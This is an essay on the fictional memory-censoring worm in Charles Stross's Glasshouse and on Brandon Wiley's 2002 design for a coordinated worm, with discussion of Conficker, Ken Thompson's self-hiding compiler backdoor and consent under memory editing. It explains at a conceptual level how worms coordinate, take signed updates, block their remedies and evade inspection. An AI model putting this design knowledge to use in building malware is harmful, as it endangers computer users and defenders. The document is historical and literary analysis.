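# Curious Yellow: the memory-censoring worm in Charles Stross's Glasshouse

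## The 2002 worm design called Curious Yellow

Curious Yellow is a fictional computer worm in *Glasshouse*, a 2006 science fiction novel by the British writer Charles Stross. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a user's help. Stross's worm infects machines that take people apart, hold them briefly as data and rebuild them, and it deletes parts of their memories as they pass through. That deletion is its payload, which is what a worm does to a machine or person once it has arrived. While the machine holds them, the travellers are uploaded minds, which are minds kept as data that someone can store, copy, change or run. In computer security, data has integrity when nobody has changed it without authority. The novel bears on the safety of digital minds because the data that loses its integrity is a person's memory.

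Stross took the name and much of the design from the programmer Brandon Wiley, whose essay *Curious Yellow* reached a wide readership in October 2002. Wiley's worm was only a design. Engineers had already borrowed the word "worm" from a novel, John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), according to Wikipedia's *Computer worm*. Brunner's hero releases a data-gathering worm against the powerful people who run a national information network that produces conformity, and the worm sabotages every attempt to monitor it.

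### Dividing the work

The worms of the early 2000s mostly searched for new machines at random. Code Red, which spread through Microsoft web servers in July 2001, tried addresses by chance, and each new copy did the same. Growth of this kind follows the equation for an epidemic in a closed population. Let a be the share of vulnerable machines that already have the worm, and K the number that one infected machine can find and infect per hour at the start. Then

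da/dt = K a (1 − a).

When a is small, few copies are searching for machines to infect, so the worm spreads slowly. When a is close to 1, almost every vulnerable machine that a copy finds is already infected, so the search achieves little. Throughout, the random probing fills networks with unusual traffic, which administrators notice.

Wiley called this a greedy strategy because each copy reproduces as fast as it can, whatever the other copies are doing, which leads to early detection. In an interview with Marti in *How Can You Defend Against a Superworm?*, he compared ordinary worms to Adam Smith's economics and a coordinated worm to John Nash's, since copies that hold back locally can spread further overall.

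Wiley started from two designs that Stuart Staniford, Vern Paxson and Nicholas Weaver published in the summer of 2002. Their Warhol worm would skip the slow early stage of spreading by carrying a list of likely targets prepared before release. They estimated that it could reach most vulnerable machines in about fifteen minutes. Their Flash worm would carry a nearly complete list and need about thirty seconds. The same paper also dealt with part of the waste late in the spread. *Geekspeak* (Dyck, 2002), which previewed the paper in the trade magazine eWeek, mentioned worms that split up the address space to reduce duplicate scans. Wiley also wanted the copies to stay organised for as long as the infection lasted, so that they could find one another, share out work and take new instructions.

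The obstacle is the amount of communication required. If every copy in a network of one million had to communicate with every other, there would be about 500 billion pairs, and their messages could use more capacity than the random scanning they replaced. Wiley found the answer in peer-to-peer file networks, where ordinary computers store a shared collection with no central server. Such a network needs a rule for assigning files to computers that each computer can apply on its own. Wiley used the same approach to assign targets instead of files. Each copy of the worm is responsible for a share of the targets, and when it finds one outside its share, it passes the information on without keeping it.

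The file-sharing scheme he chose, Chord, gives each computer only a few contacts. If the computers are arranged in a ring, each has a contact about halfway round, another a quarter of the way, another an eighth, and so on down to its neighbour. A message can then cover at least half of the remaining distance at every step. In a network of N computers, each needs about log₂ N contacts, and a message needs at most about log₂ N steps. Since 2²⁰ is about one million, each copy of the worm in a network of that size tracks about 20 others. In a network of ten million, each tracks about 23.

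Wiley's subtitle for the essay, "The First Coordinated Worm Design", is a slight overstatement. A year earlier, Nazario, Anderson and colleagues (2001), in *The Future of Internet Worms*, had reviewed the limits of existing worms and outlined successors that defenders would find harder to identify and remove. The Warhol paper included a sketch of worms that pass signed commands to one another. Wiley's contribution was to use a known, efficient structure for the coordination and to consider at length what the worm's owner could do with it.

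### A worm that takes orders

Because every copy can reach every other in a few steps, the owner can change the worm after releasing it. Wiley estimated that new code would reach the whole network in less than 15 seconds. In a network of a million machines, that allows about three quarters of a second for each of twenty steps, which is plausible. But he had no running system to measure, and in the interview with Marti he gave 30 seconds. Either figure is far faster than people can learn of a flaw, write a patch and persuade others to install it. When someone discovers a new weakness in another kind of machine, the owner can send out code to exploit it before most administrators have heard about it, so machines that were safe at first may later become vulnerable.

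A worm that accepted new code from anyone would soon be taken over, so Wiley required signed updates. The worm accepts new code only if it carries a cryptographic signature made with the owner's private key. Each copy of the worm carries the matching public key, which can check a signature but not produce one. Whoever holds the private key therefore controls the whole network. Wiley expected rivals to hunt for the key, at first by searching computers and later by tracing the owner and using spying, threats, lawsuits or arrest. Although the design has no central server, control is still centralised in a person or group who can be coerced.

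After it has spread, the worm can lie dormant until its owner wants to use it. Its payload is therefore more separate from the infection than in earlier worms. An analyst who captured a dormant copy and understood all its code could learn how it spread but still not know its purpose, because the owner might not have chosen one yet.

Wiley's list of possible uses begins with crude ones, such as crashing most of the Internet or having all the infected machines flood a victim with traffic. He thought flooding was a poor use of such a network because the victim's computer would probably be infected too, and the worm could simply shut it down. If it wasn't infected, the worm could make the machines around it drop traffic sent to it and stop would-be visitors' machines from trying to connect. Wiley wrote that the worm could make any host "simply cease to exist as far as the network is concerned".

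He then turned to web pages, which infected machines can alter if they carry the traffic between a site and its readers. The copy on the server stays intact, so administrators who inspect it find nothing wrong, and they cannot control what readers see. Encryption between browser and server, now normal on the web, blocks changes made along the route. It does not protect a reader whose own computer has the worm, because that computer decrypts the page before showing it.

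The worm could use the same power to block its cure. Wiley predicted that as soon as a site offered a remedy, Curious Yellow would make the site vanish from the Internet, and defenders would have to disconnect machines and carry repairs to them on disks. In the interview with Marti, he said that flooding such sites would not be worth it, because the worm outruns the repairs anyway and the sites could record the addresses of the attacking machines. The two positions are compatible if the worm instead keeps readers' requests from reaching the site, which leaves the site nothing to record.

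Both uses were already censorship, four years before the novel. A third party decides what people may read, without acting against the author or changing the original text. Readers have no reason to suspect an altered page, because it looks like any other. The owner has the most pressing reason to suppress information about the worm itself and how to remove it. Stross only had to move the censorship from the page to the reader's memory.

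### Curious Blue

Wiley saw one defence, a counter-worm he named Curious Blue. It would spread security patches the same way Curious Yellow spreads attacks, and it would have to be on every computer beforehand. Whenever someone found a new flaw, the owners of the two networks would race to reach each computer first, one to patch the flaw and the other to exploit it. He imagined several companies selling competing versions of Curious Blue, with different guarantees, and any number of groups running their own Curious Yellow.

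Curious Blue and Curious Yellow are nearly the same program. Each sits on a vast number of machines and waits for code to run. An attacker who finds a flaw in Curious Blue, or gets hold of its private key, gains control of all the machines it protects, and defenders could capture Curious Yellow the same way. Wiley compared the reversal to a move in Othello, the board game in which placing one piece can flip whole rows to the other colour.

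Wiley thought that a milder version of this had already happened. Kazaa, a popular file-sharing program of the time, quietly installed a second network called Altnet. No break-in was needed, because users had agreed to a licence with a clause deep inside it that let Altnet receive new code and change settings on their computers. Wiley cited, with some doubt, a figure of 2.5 million machines. Another program, Morpheus, had used the same underlying network as Kazaa until an update shut its users out. The update turned out to have come from the company behind Kazaa, and Wiley called this the first case of warfare between strains.

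The essay's last general section, "Who Do You Trust?", describes a world in which the owner of a computer can keep it off the Internet for good, accept near-certain infection, or deliberately hand control to whoever runs a version of Curious Blue. People who choose Curious Blue then have to judge whether their version works and whether it has a flaw that would let someone else take it over. Wiley offered no way to be online without giving someone else control. A signed update doesn't solve this, because the signature shows who sent the code but not whether the sender means well.

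He never explained the names. The most likely source is a pair of Swedish films by Vilgot Sjöman from the late 1960s, *I Am Curious (Yellow)* and *I Am Curious (Blue)*, which would account for both colours. Another possible source is Jeff Noon's novel *Vurt* (1993), in which people enter shared dreams by putting drugged feathers in their mouths. One of the dangerous feathers is a Curious Yellow, and a programmer who liked science fiction might well have known the book. Both explanations are inferred from the matching words.

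### Reception in 2002 and 2003

The essay spread quickly through weblogs. Boing Boing's *Curious Yellow*, posted on 24 October 2002, called it a great white paper and recalled an earlier panel at the South by Southwest festival, where the speakers had frightened themselves by discussing why such a worm was almost inevitable. On the same day the programmer Aaron Swartz (2002) praised the essay as both engineering and comedy. He compared the struggle between the two networks to *True Names*, Vernor Vinge's novella about rival powers in a computer network, but found Wiley's version far more likely. He asked any reader planning to take over the Internet to give him 24 hours' notice. Wiley also presented the design at the Black Hat security conference. In a summary of the talk published on OODA Loop, he called Nimda, a 2001 worm that spread by several routes at once, "very nice" but not very stealthy.

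Readers of the technology forum Slashdot were more skeptical. In the thread under jpmccord's *Curious Yellow, Superworm*, the most developed objection was that too few machines would be useful to the worm, because each had to be open to infection, have a fixed address and run unattended. The commenter argued that most home computers connected only intermittently and that owners would find and clean the rest, so the worm would peak and then decay. He called the essay "interesting fiction". Another reader replied that he regularly patched his permanently connected Linux machine but looked at it only about once a day, so a quiet infection could go unnoticed for twelve hours and perhaps for weeks. Others pointed out that file-sharing networks worked well without fixed addresses.

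The next large outbreak, Slammer in January 2003, supported the second reader's view. Willison (2003), in *SQL slammer analysed*, relayed a finding that most of the infections came through a database component embedded in other products, which owners were less likely to patch or shield from the Internet than the full database server. Slammer lacked the coordination in Wiley's design, but it showed how many exposed machines no one was maintaining.

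Some Slashdot commenters cared less about whether the worm would work than about who would control it. One feared foreign governments, and his own even more, and imagined a law that put such a program into every operating system in the name of fighting terrorism or child pornography. Another commenter wrote that a really sinister worm would leave computers running but change numbers in people's spreadsheets and documents by small random amounts. Of all the suggestions in the thread, this attack on data integrity is the closest to what Stross's worm does to people.

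### Nachi and Conficker

Some real worms had parts of the design, but none had all of it. Laughing Meme's *The Super Worm* (2002), written within days of the essay's release, named Slapper as the first peer-to-peer worm in the wild.

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread through Windows machines. A second worm, known as Nachi, Welchia or msblast.d, followed within days. Security companies generally say that Nachi entered through the same flaw as Blaster, removed Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch, all without permission. Meltzer (2003), in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, placed it in a growing group of "good" worms and expected the usual argument over how bad such worms are. *Security UPDATE, August 27, 2003* (2003), a Windows newsletter, ran a headline asking whether it was a vigilante or merely poorly disguised. One reader at Slashdot (2003) illustrated the Othello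 problem by wondering about the release of an "anti-anti-Blaster-worm-worm-worm".

Nachi was similar to Curious Blue but inferior. It arrived after the outbreak instead of before it, it had no network for delivering the next patch, and its scanning congested the networks it was meant to help. It also ran without people's consent, and in Wiley's account Curious Blue was tolerable only because people had consented to it.

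Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, came closer to Curious Yellow. On the standard account, it infected millions of Windows machines, accepted only updates signed by its makers and, in later versions, passed them directly between infected machines. It also stopped infected machines from reaching many security companies' websites. Wiley had described a worm hiding its cure in this way, but on a larger scale; Conficker left the sites available to everyone else. For long stretches its owners did very little with it. It never held anything close to the majority of the Internet that Wiley had in mind, so its owners could not have rewritten the web for people whose machines were clean.

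No counter-worm defeated it. The nearest thing to Curious Blue in ordinary use is the automatic update. Operating system makers use it to send signed code to hundreds of millions of computers, usually in the background. The owners of those computers have accepted the bargain Wiley offered at the end of his essay, and most have never had to think about whom they are trusting.

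## How the worm works in Glasshouse

On 25 October 2002, a day after Wiley's essay began to spread through weblogs, Stross described it on his blog as "a design study for a really scary worm". He singled out the worm's use of file-sharing algorithms and the way the infected network would resist anyone who tried to clean it. Both features appear in the novel, but the worm there travels inside people.

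The plot came later, from a different source. Stross thought of it on 23 March 2003, while talking to a friend in a pub. He started writing on 8 April and finished a first draft in three weeks of twelve-hour days. In *Individuality, Obedience, and Atrocity*, a speech accepting the Prometheus Award for the book, Stross (2007) recalled being disappointed by a new John Varley novel. In Varley's earlier fiction people change sex for a weekend or buy an extra pair of arms, and Stross decided to write a book of that kind himself. He combined it with the Stanford prison study of the early 1970s, in which the psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners and had to stop early because the guards became abusive. Stross's experimenters randomly assign people to be men or women in an imitation of 20th-century America. The war over the worm explains why the volunteers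 have gaps in their memories and what the experimenters have to hide.

*Glasshouse* came out in the summer of 2006. In *Slow Down Charlie! On Glasshouse and Merchant Princess*, a reviewer at Laughing Meme, a weblog that had covered superworms in 2002, was delighted to find Curious Yellow used as a plot device but noticed no acknowledgement of the original. People usually cite a comment under Stross's 2013 blog post "Crib Sheet: Glasshouse" as the source for his debt to the original design. The debt is hard to doubt even without that comment, because Stross had written about the design and kept its name.

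### Gates, netlinks and backups

The novel takes place in the 27th century. People live in self-governing societies called polities, mostly in huge artificial habitats around dim stars. Two kinds of gate connect the polities. A T-gate is a wormhole that links two places directly, so a person who steps through arrives instantly and unchanged. An A-gate, or assembler, takes apart whatever is inside it, records the structure and rebuilds it from the record. People use A-gates to make furniture and food, but the machines also work on people. L. Timmel Duchamp's review in Strange Horizons quotes the narrator, Robin, describing this use as "deconstructing folks right down to the atomic level".

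Stross's characters have physical bodies, and they eat, fight and get pregnant. They become data only while an A-gate is processing them, but that happens often, because they use A-gates to travel, heal injuries, change their bodies and make backups. A gate can use a backup to rebuild someone who has died. Each passage through a gate gives whoever runs it a chance to write to the person's mind. In *Glasshouse*, a review of the novel, Hibbert (2007) wrote that anyone who controls the gates "can control what comes out the other end".

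The traveller cannot watch this happen. Everyone has a netlink, an implant that connects them to the networks and the gates. Sáez Garrido (2018), in *Temporary Transgenderism in Charles Stross's Glasshouse*, quotes Robin's account of making a backup. The user sits down in the gate and tells the netlink to begin, and the netlink switches the user off as it starts sending the state of their brain to the gate's temporary store. The implant therefore has a direct channel to the gate and stays active while its owner is unconscious.

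A T-gate can't edit people, but on its own it doesn't check them either. Polities that want to screen visitors can use a military-grade A-gate, which takes arrivals apart, holds the record in quarantine while searching it for threats, and rebuilds those who pass. This is the most thorough way to inspect a traveller, but it relies on the same kind of machine that can infect one.

### The infection cycle

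The cycle begins when a traveller enters an infected A-gate. While the gate holds the traveller as data, the worm deletes mainly historical knowledge, especially of the time before the Republic of Is, the union of polities that existed when the worm appeared. It also writes a copy of its kernel, the core of the program, and code to start it into the traveller's netlink. The gate then rebuilds the traveller with these changes.

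When the traveller reaches a clean A-gate, the infection makes them feel compelled to put the gate into debugging mode, enter a set of commands and upload. The commands are probably necessary because a gate in normal use records the contents of a netlink rather than running them as a program. In debugging mode, the gate runs the start-up code and copies the worm into its own working memory, and it then infects the people who use it. TV Tropes, a fan-written guide to fiction, describes the same loop, in which gates infect people and people infect other gates.

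The nearest real precedent is the floppy-disk virus of the 1980s, which is older than the Internet worms that Wiley studied. Few personal computers had a network connection then, so viruses spread on disks. Some were stored in the part of the disk that a computer reads first when it starts up, so they ran before anything else. In *Glasshouse*, the traveller carries the worm, as the disk did, and also brings it to the next machine, as the disk's user did.

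That makes Stross's worm a borderline worm, since a person has to act before it can spread. In their reviews of *Glasshouse*, Kirkus Reviews calls it a "cyberworm" and Publishers Weekly calls it a virus. Ordinary malicious software that needs a user's help has to trick the user, for instance with a tempting email attachment. Stross's worm doesn't have to, because it has already given its victim the urge to help.

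Spreading through travellers is slow by Wiley's standards. If the number of infected gates doubled every day, one infected gate would become about a million in twenty days. The Flash worm would have needed less than a minute. But the worm in Glasshouse can reach places that have no data connection to an infected network. A polity that cut every communications link could still catch it by admitting one refugee who later used an A-gate.

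Once a set number of gates in a network have the worm, they start to communicate with one another. They open privileged channels for commands, and controllers with the right authentication keys can direct them remotely. Since an A-gate can build any object it has a template for, the infected gates can make weapons, attack chosen targets and defend themselves. Wiley wanted his copies to coordinate while they were still spreading, but Stross's stay separate until there are enough of them, so a newly infected gate sends no messages that could reveal the infection.

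### The Censorship Wars

Curious Yellow appeared late in a long conflict. About 300 years before the novel opens, rival factions began using A-gates to spread worms that censored historical data and people's memories, including memories of why the fighting had started. These Censorship Wars lasted almost a century, or two centuries according to one villain. Nobody in the book knows who made Curious Yellow, the most destructive of the worms.

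The attackers singled out historians. A reader's review in LibraryThing's *Glasshouse* describes the worm targeting historians' brains as they used the gates, and Bureau 42's *Novel Review* also mentions attacks on historians in particular. This fits the worm's purpose, because a historian who has read a destroyed archive can write much of it down again. Glenn (2025), in *SEMIOPUNK (39)*, describes the deletion of both historical records and collective memories.

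The historical record was already thin before Curious Yellow. People in the novel call the period from about 1950 to 2040 the Dark Ages because so little information from it survives. Fiore, one of the experimenters, blames ancestors who kept replacing their storage systems and discarding the old ones, which left the data unreadable. StoryGraph reviewer nleiby points out that this history was lost because there were too many incompatible systems, whereas Curious Yellow spread easily because later societies had unified theirs.

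The worm broke the Republic of Is into isolated polities, which put up heavy firewalls to filter what could enter from their neighbours. Because travellers carried the infection, this amounted to closing borders.

The main resistance in the novel comes from a militia called the Linebarger Cats. Sáez Garrido quotes Stross's description of them as "an informal group of refugees, dissidents, and generally uncooperative alienists". Their name honours Paul Linebarger, who wrote science fiction as Cordwainer Smith. Stross called him the father of psychological warfare in a Gizmodo interview. The Cats rewrote the worm's code to work as an immune system and gradually introduced the new version into the A-gates. Millions of people died as the original worm resisted.

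nleiby's account of the same campaign has more soldiers and less code. Insurgents, copied many times over into tank-like bodies, capture infected gates and replace them one by one, at a terrible cost in fighters and bystanders. Robin served in this way, which is why he says that he used to be a tank regiment. The two accounts are compatible, and Wiley's design suggests why the Cats would need to do both. A check on keys or signatures stops outsiders from sending commands over the network. It does little against someone who has physical possession of the machine and can replace the whole program, including the part that does the checking. An army that lacks the controllers' keys can still take the gates.

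Capturing the gates wasn't enough, because infected people could bring the worm back. In one of Robin's flashbacks, the Cats save people by cutting off their heads, since a clean gate can record the brain, remove the worm and build a new body.

The Cats' victory is the Othello move that Wiley had described, the capture of a rival's network. Stross wrote his first draft about four months before Nachi, the real worm that removed Blaster, though he had three years to revise it. After the defeat of Curious Yellow, the move happened again in reverse, when several dictatorships altered copies of the worm and used them to rule populations whose minds they had edited. Stross calls such a regime a cognitive dictatorship. Opponents brought these regimes down one at a time, and the surviving polities built clean A-gates and cautiously reconnected. The Invisible Republic, where the novel opens, is one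 of the largest of the new networks.

### The purpose of the Glasshouse experiment

Robin has recently had most of his memories removed, and someone is trying to kill him. For safety, he joins an experiment whose stated aim is to recover lost knowledge of the Dark Ages by having volunteers live as people did then. It takes place in the Glasshouse, a former prison for war criminals aboard a ship between the stars. He wakes there in a woman's body with the name Reeve. The experimenters watch everyone and award points for staying in character. Hibbert notes that a participant who breaks the rules can also lose points for the rest of the group.

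The experiment's history is poor. Duchamp lists mistakes such as Fair Trade coffee beans in a society that forbids women to wear pockets, and complains that Robin, who is supposedly a historian, never wonders about them. Other details are more sinister. The LibraryThing reviewer notices that the contract sets a minimum stay of about three years but no maximum, and that the women have become fertile. According to TV Tropes, the experimenters also forbid birth control.

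The people in charge, Yourdon, Fiore and Hanta, are war criminals posing as researchers. Kirkus Reviews identifies Yourdon and Fiore as notorious collaborators with Curious Yellow. Sáez Garrido thinks the novel leaves their real aim unclear, but nleiby calls the re-enactment a front for spreading updated versions of the worm. The LibraryThing reviewer suspects that the children are part of this, as a new population that has never known the outside world and will one day re-infect it. That would explain the fertility, the open-ended contract and the isolation. People brought up in the Glasshouse would have no earlier memories to contradict what the experimenters taught them, and when they left they could carry the new worm to clean gates.

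The new version would have to get past the defences people built after the war. One of these is a warning system that makes an infected person unable to hear the words "I love you". Some readers mistake this for an effect of the worm itself, according to TV Tropes. The phrase is probably a joke about ILOVEYOU, a real worm that spread by email in 2000.

Robin turns out to be an agent sent to find out what was going on. He had his memories suppressed before he went in so that the experimenters would not find the mission when they examined his mind. Reeve later uses the same method, making a copy of herself and deleting her own memory of it. When the experimenters catch her trying to escape, they edit her into obedience and assume the danger is over, while the copy goes on planning a revolt.

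The rebels win after a bloody battle and shut the experiment down. Sam, Reeve's husband in the experiment, dies in the fighting, but a backup survives. Sam was Kay, a woman Robin had met before the experiment, and Reeve becomes Robin again and marries her. Bureau 42 found this conclusion too pat for the book. Peter Wilkinson, a commenter in Crooked Timber's *Charles Stross open thread* (2009), found the happy ending worrying and began to wonder what it was hiding.

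### The two worms compared

| | Wiley's worm | Stross's worm |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Network connections between computers | The netlinks of people who move between A-gates |
| Coordination | During the spread, with each copy tracking a few others | Only after enough gates in a network have the worm |
| Control | The owner sends signed updates | Controllers with the right keys send commands |
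| Defence against removal | Infected machines keep users from reaching a remedy | Infected gates build weapons and fight |
| Cure | Curious Blue, which must be on every computer beforehand | A rewritten copy of the worm, which the Cats introduce after the outbreak |
| Reuse by others | Anyone who obtains the key or finds a flaw could take over | The Cats make it an immune system, and dictators later alter copies to rule their subjects |

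Stross kept most of the structure of Wiley's worm and made two large additions. The payload acts on memory, and the victim carries the infection. Wiley kept the payload separate from the means of spreading, but Stross's worm uses its ability to write to a mind for both. It can remove what the traveller knows and add the urge that infects the next gate.

An attack on memory is harder to detect than an attack on web pages. Someone reading a page that Wiley's worm has altered may remember the original text, or may ask a friend whose computer is clean. But a person who has lost all knowledge of an event has no reason to ask about it, and if the worm has also reached the archives and the historians, there may be nobody left who could answer.

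Because the victims of Curious Yellow also carry it, people in *Glasshouse* can stay safe by never entering an A-gate, much as a computer can be protected by keeping it off the Internet. But A-gates cure disease, reverse ageing and keep backups, so anyone who avoids them will eventually die for good.

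## What Stross and his readers drew from the worm

Stross explained the political idea behind the novel in his acceptance speech for the Prometheus Award, which the Libertarian Futurist Society gives to science fiction about freedom. He said one thing had held throughout history: "tyranny stops at your nose". A king or dictator could control what people said and did in public, but not what they privately thought of him. A cognitive dictatorship is new because it can edit memories, which removes that limit.

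This is too strong as a historical claim. Governments have long shaped private belief through schools, newspapers and falsified records, and many people have sincerely loved the tyrants who ruled them. Glenn even applies Stross's term to the 2020s, when he sees people deleting historical records and altering collective memories without any machine that edits brains. Kara Babcock, a Canadian teacher who reviewed the novel on her website, makes the milder point that misinformation and deepfake video can leave two people with different memories of the same event.

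Propaganda, however, has to overcome what people already remember. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Winston Smith's job is to rewrite old newspapers, but he still remembers some of the original text. To change his mind, the Party has to arrest him and torture him at length. Stross's worm would have needed only one trip through a gate. Winston's skepticism would not have protected him, because there would have been no claim for him to doubt. A regime with such a worm could change the minds of everyone who used the gates as thoroughly as the Party changes Winston's.

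The victim cannot find the edit by introspection, because any feeling of certainty comes from the same edited brain. A crude edit might still leave clues, such as a scar the victim cannot explain or a friend they cannot remember meeting. To escape notice, the worm would have to remove or explain everything connected with the targeted memory. Even a victim who notices a gap cannot tell from it who made the edit or why.

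The Censorship Wars show the same problem in a whole society. The winners, Stross said in the speech, know that they won but are not sure why anyone fought. They know only that somebody wanted to remove something from their history. Nobody can say what it was, so the attempt seems to have worked, even if the censors lost the war. The winners cannot judge whether the missing knowledge was worth the deaths, and they might not recognise a second attempt to suppress it.

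Even the victory is uncertain. In Gizmodo's *Charles Stross Talks to io9 About Sex, Prison, and Politics*, Stross called Robin "a notoriously unreliable narrator". Robin thinks his side won and that the Glasshouse reprocesses the other side's war criminals. But he has lost most of his memories and is inside the Glasshouse himself, so Stross asked how anyone could know that Robin was right. Readers learn about the war mainly from Robin, whose memory other people have had the chance to edit.

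### Robin's reasoning when he wakes

L. Timmel Duchamp's review in Strange Horizons follows Robin as he wakes inside the experiment, in an unfamiliar body and with no memory of agreeing to come. He first thinks that someone has tampered with his backup. Then he finds a more ordinary explanation, that he is the backup and another version of him has died. But he notices that his cloth leggings, which a gate should have copied along with him, are gone, so he decides that someone has hacked him. After a shower he reads a message from the experimenters headed READ ME NOW. He concludes that he probably did consent, and wavers between relief and alarm at what he has signed.

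The missing leggings are evidence against a routine restoration after an accident, but they don't help Robin choose between tampering and consent. He might have signed the contract after making his last backup, and the experimenters might then have built him from that backup. Or someone might have stolen the backup and put him there against his will, in which case the thief could have written the message. Either way, he would wake with no memory of signing, and the old backup would explain the gap.

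Duchamp suggests that Robin has enough faith in the system to conclude that he consented. That seems right, since nothing he finds in the room points to consent. Robin's guess turns out to be correct, but he cannot yet know that he consented in order to come as an agent.

The worm could also have given him a memory of consenting. An example with invented numbers shows how little that memory would tell him. Suppose that, before considering what he remembers, Robin puts the chance that someone forged his consent at 1%. Suppose also that a forged memory feels exactly like a real one, so he would have the memory in either case. By Bayes' rule, the chance of forgery given the memory is

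(0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.01.

It is still 1%. The memory may feel completely convincing, but it has not changed the odds at all.

Now suppose he finds a record of his consent outside his own head, perhaps with a witness in another polity. Real consent would always leave such a record, and a forger could fake it only one time in ten. The chance of forgery becomes

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.001,

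or about 0.1%. A second record of the same quality would lower it to about 0.01%, but only if faking the first did not make the second any easier to fake. Two documents from the same office may be worth little more than one.

Someone who lives under a cognitive dictatorship should start with an estimated chance of forgery much higher than 1%. If he starts at 50%, the same outside record lowers that to about 9%. But he may not know that he lives under one, because the regime can delete that knowledge too. He would then calculate correctly from a starting figure that was far too low.

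### When the checking machine is compromised

An outside record is also useless if the forger controls the machine that checks it. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a version of this problem in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He explained how he had planted a flaw in a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into the binary code a computer runs.

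Thompson first altered the compiler to recognise the source code of the Unix login program and, whenever it translated that program, to add a second password that would let him log in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added another alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source and put both alterations into the translated version. He compiled this source once, installed the result as the official compiler and removed both alterations from the source. From then on, anyone who compiled the clean source with the official compiler got a compromised compiler, and reading the source would not reveal it.

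An A-gate has a similar role for people, so an infected gate could start with a clean record and still produce an altered traveller. If the same gate also does the inspection, as the military-grade gates do, it can report that nothing is wrong. In the numerical example, a gate the forger controlled would confirm the false record every time instead of one time in ten, so the chance of forgery would return to 1%.

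Thompson warned that such flaws are harder to find at lower levels of a machine, and he thought a well-installed one in a processor's microcode, the built-in instructions beneath ordinary programs, would be almost impossible to detect. A-gates work on atoms, so there is hardly a lower level from which to check them. His moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", but anyone who needs a new body from an A-gate would find it hard to avoid relying on other people's code.

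The programmer David A. Wheeler later worked out a partial defence for compilers. It compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, compiles the same source again with the result, and compares the final version with the original. Any difference needs an explanation. The method fails if the second compiler contains the same hidden flaw. People in *Glasshouse* could compare two gates in the same way, but travellers carry the worm between gates, so anyone making the comparison would face Wiley's question of whom to trust, because they would first need a reason to think the second gate was clean.

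### Consent and responsibility

Babcock takes up a question Reeve raises in the novel. If someone edits your memory so that you remember consenting, does it matter that you never did? Babcock leaves the question open, though she thinks the power to edit memory might be more dangerous than weapons of mass destruction.

It matters whether a person actually consented, even if they remember doing so, because consent is given at a particular time and a memory of it is only evidence. A forged signature is invalid even if it fools the person whose name it is, though that person won't complain. The case is harder when the edit changes what a person wants, as it does when the experimenters make Reeve obedient. Her willingness afterwards may be sincere, but it can't count as permission for the edit because the edit produced it.

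Robin's situation is different because a later version of him may have signed for an earlier one. Duchamp compares this to a fifty-year-old making a decision that binds the person they were at thirty, whereas ordinarily our younger selves bind our older ones. On her reading, anyone in the novel who is free to make copies of themselves must also accept whatever those copies agree to, including the loss of all civil rights. The Libertarian Futurist Society's *Personal identity, liberty, gender and power* (2020), an appreciation of the novel, concludes that a working legal system needs an unambiguous definition of who has a given identity. Such a definition could establish that both copies are legally Robin, but it would not settle whether the one who never saw the contract should lose three years to it. Even the Robin who signed did not agree to what the experimenters actually did, because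 they lied about who they were and what they wanted.

Memory editing is also an ordinary service in the novel. *Charles Stross* (2008), a weblog post, explains that people who live for a very long time collect memories they can no longer bear, and use the assemblers to erase some or all of them and start a new life. According to Publishers Weekly, Robin is one of millions who had such a procedure after the war. Some of the memories hurt too much to keep, while others were "dangerously inconvenient for someone else". The machine may do exactly the same thing in both cases, but the second is an attack because somebody else chose the erasure.

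People who choose excision can leave themselves an explanation. Robin has a letter from his earlier self, which gives him a vague idea of who he was. But a letter is another outside record, and whoever controls an excision could also write the letter, so a victim might have the same letter as a willing patient and believe it just as much.

Two other questions in the weblog post are whether people are responsible for acts they no longer remember and what punishing them would achieve. Stross considered a similar question central to the plot. In a comment at Crooked Timber in January 2009, he asked how a society of immortals should punish, rehabilitate or reconcile members who had done terrible things when it became necessary. He added that Robin was one of them.

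The philosopher John Locke, who tied personal identity to consciousness of one's past, discussed a similar case in the 1690s. He argued that courts punish a man for what he did when drunk, even if he says he remembers nothing, because they cannot tell real forgetting from pretence. A trustworthy A-gate could show whether the memories were gone. But if real forgetting cancelled guilt, any war criminal could become innocent by having the memories removed at a clinic. Someone who chose excision to escape blame can at least be held responsible for that choice, unlike someone whose memories others removed by force. Punishing either of them might still deter other people, but it could hardly produce remorse for an act that the offender knows only from a file.

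### Obedience without editing

Most of the oppression in the Glasshouse works without editing anyone, largely through the points and pressure from neighbours. In the Gizmodo interview, Stross said that the experiment was about how systems of oppression arise and sustain themselves "once you create a privileged group" who benefit from enforcing the roles. He said he had used sex as the dividing line because it was familiar and split people roughly in half, but that skin colour, religion or left-handedness would have served as well. Sáez Garrido compares the Glasshouse to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates behave because a guard may be watching at any moment.

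On this reading, the worm is mostly background, and the real danger is something much more familiar. Stross's account of how he conceived the book supports this reading well, since he began with the Stanford prison study. The reading also suggests that a points system could achieve the same results as a cognitive dictatorship with less effort.

Duchamp did not believe in the points system. A-gates supply everyone outside with food, goods and new bodies, and she found no scene in the Invisible Republic where anyone pays for anything. Robin's therapist describes the experiment's money as an imitation of an older economy of scarcity, which implies that people outside have no such economy. Yet Robin keeps thinking about the 30,000 ecus he has saved, and other participants join in persecution and even killing for a bonus at the end. She waited for an explanation of what wealth could mean to such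 people and never found one. She also wondered why strangers at the first reception separate into groups of men and women without being told to.

Another reviewer, writing for the Libertarian Futurist Society (2007), found the characters' reactions to their new gender roles convincing. One could also answer Duchamp that status still matters when goods are plentiful, and that participants have to live among neighbours who can make them miserable. That would explain some of the conformity, but not why the characters themselves talk about future wealth, so her objection to the world Stross built still stands.

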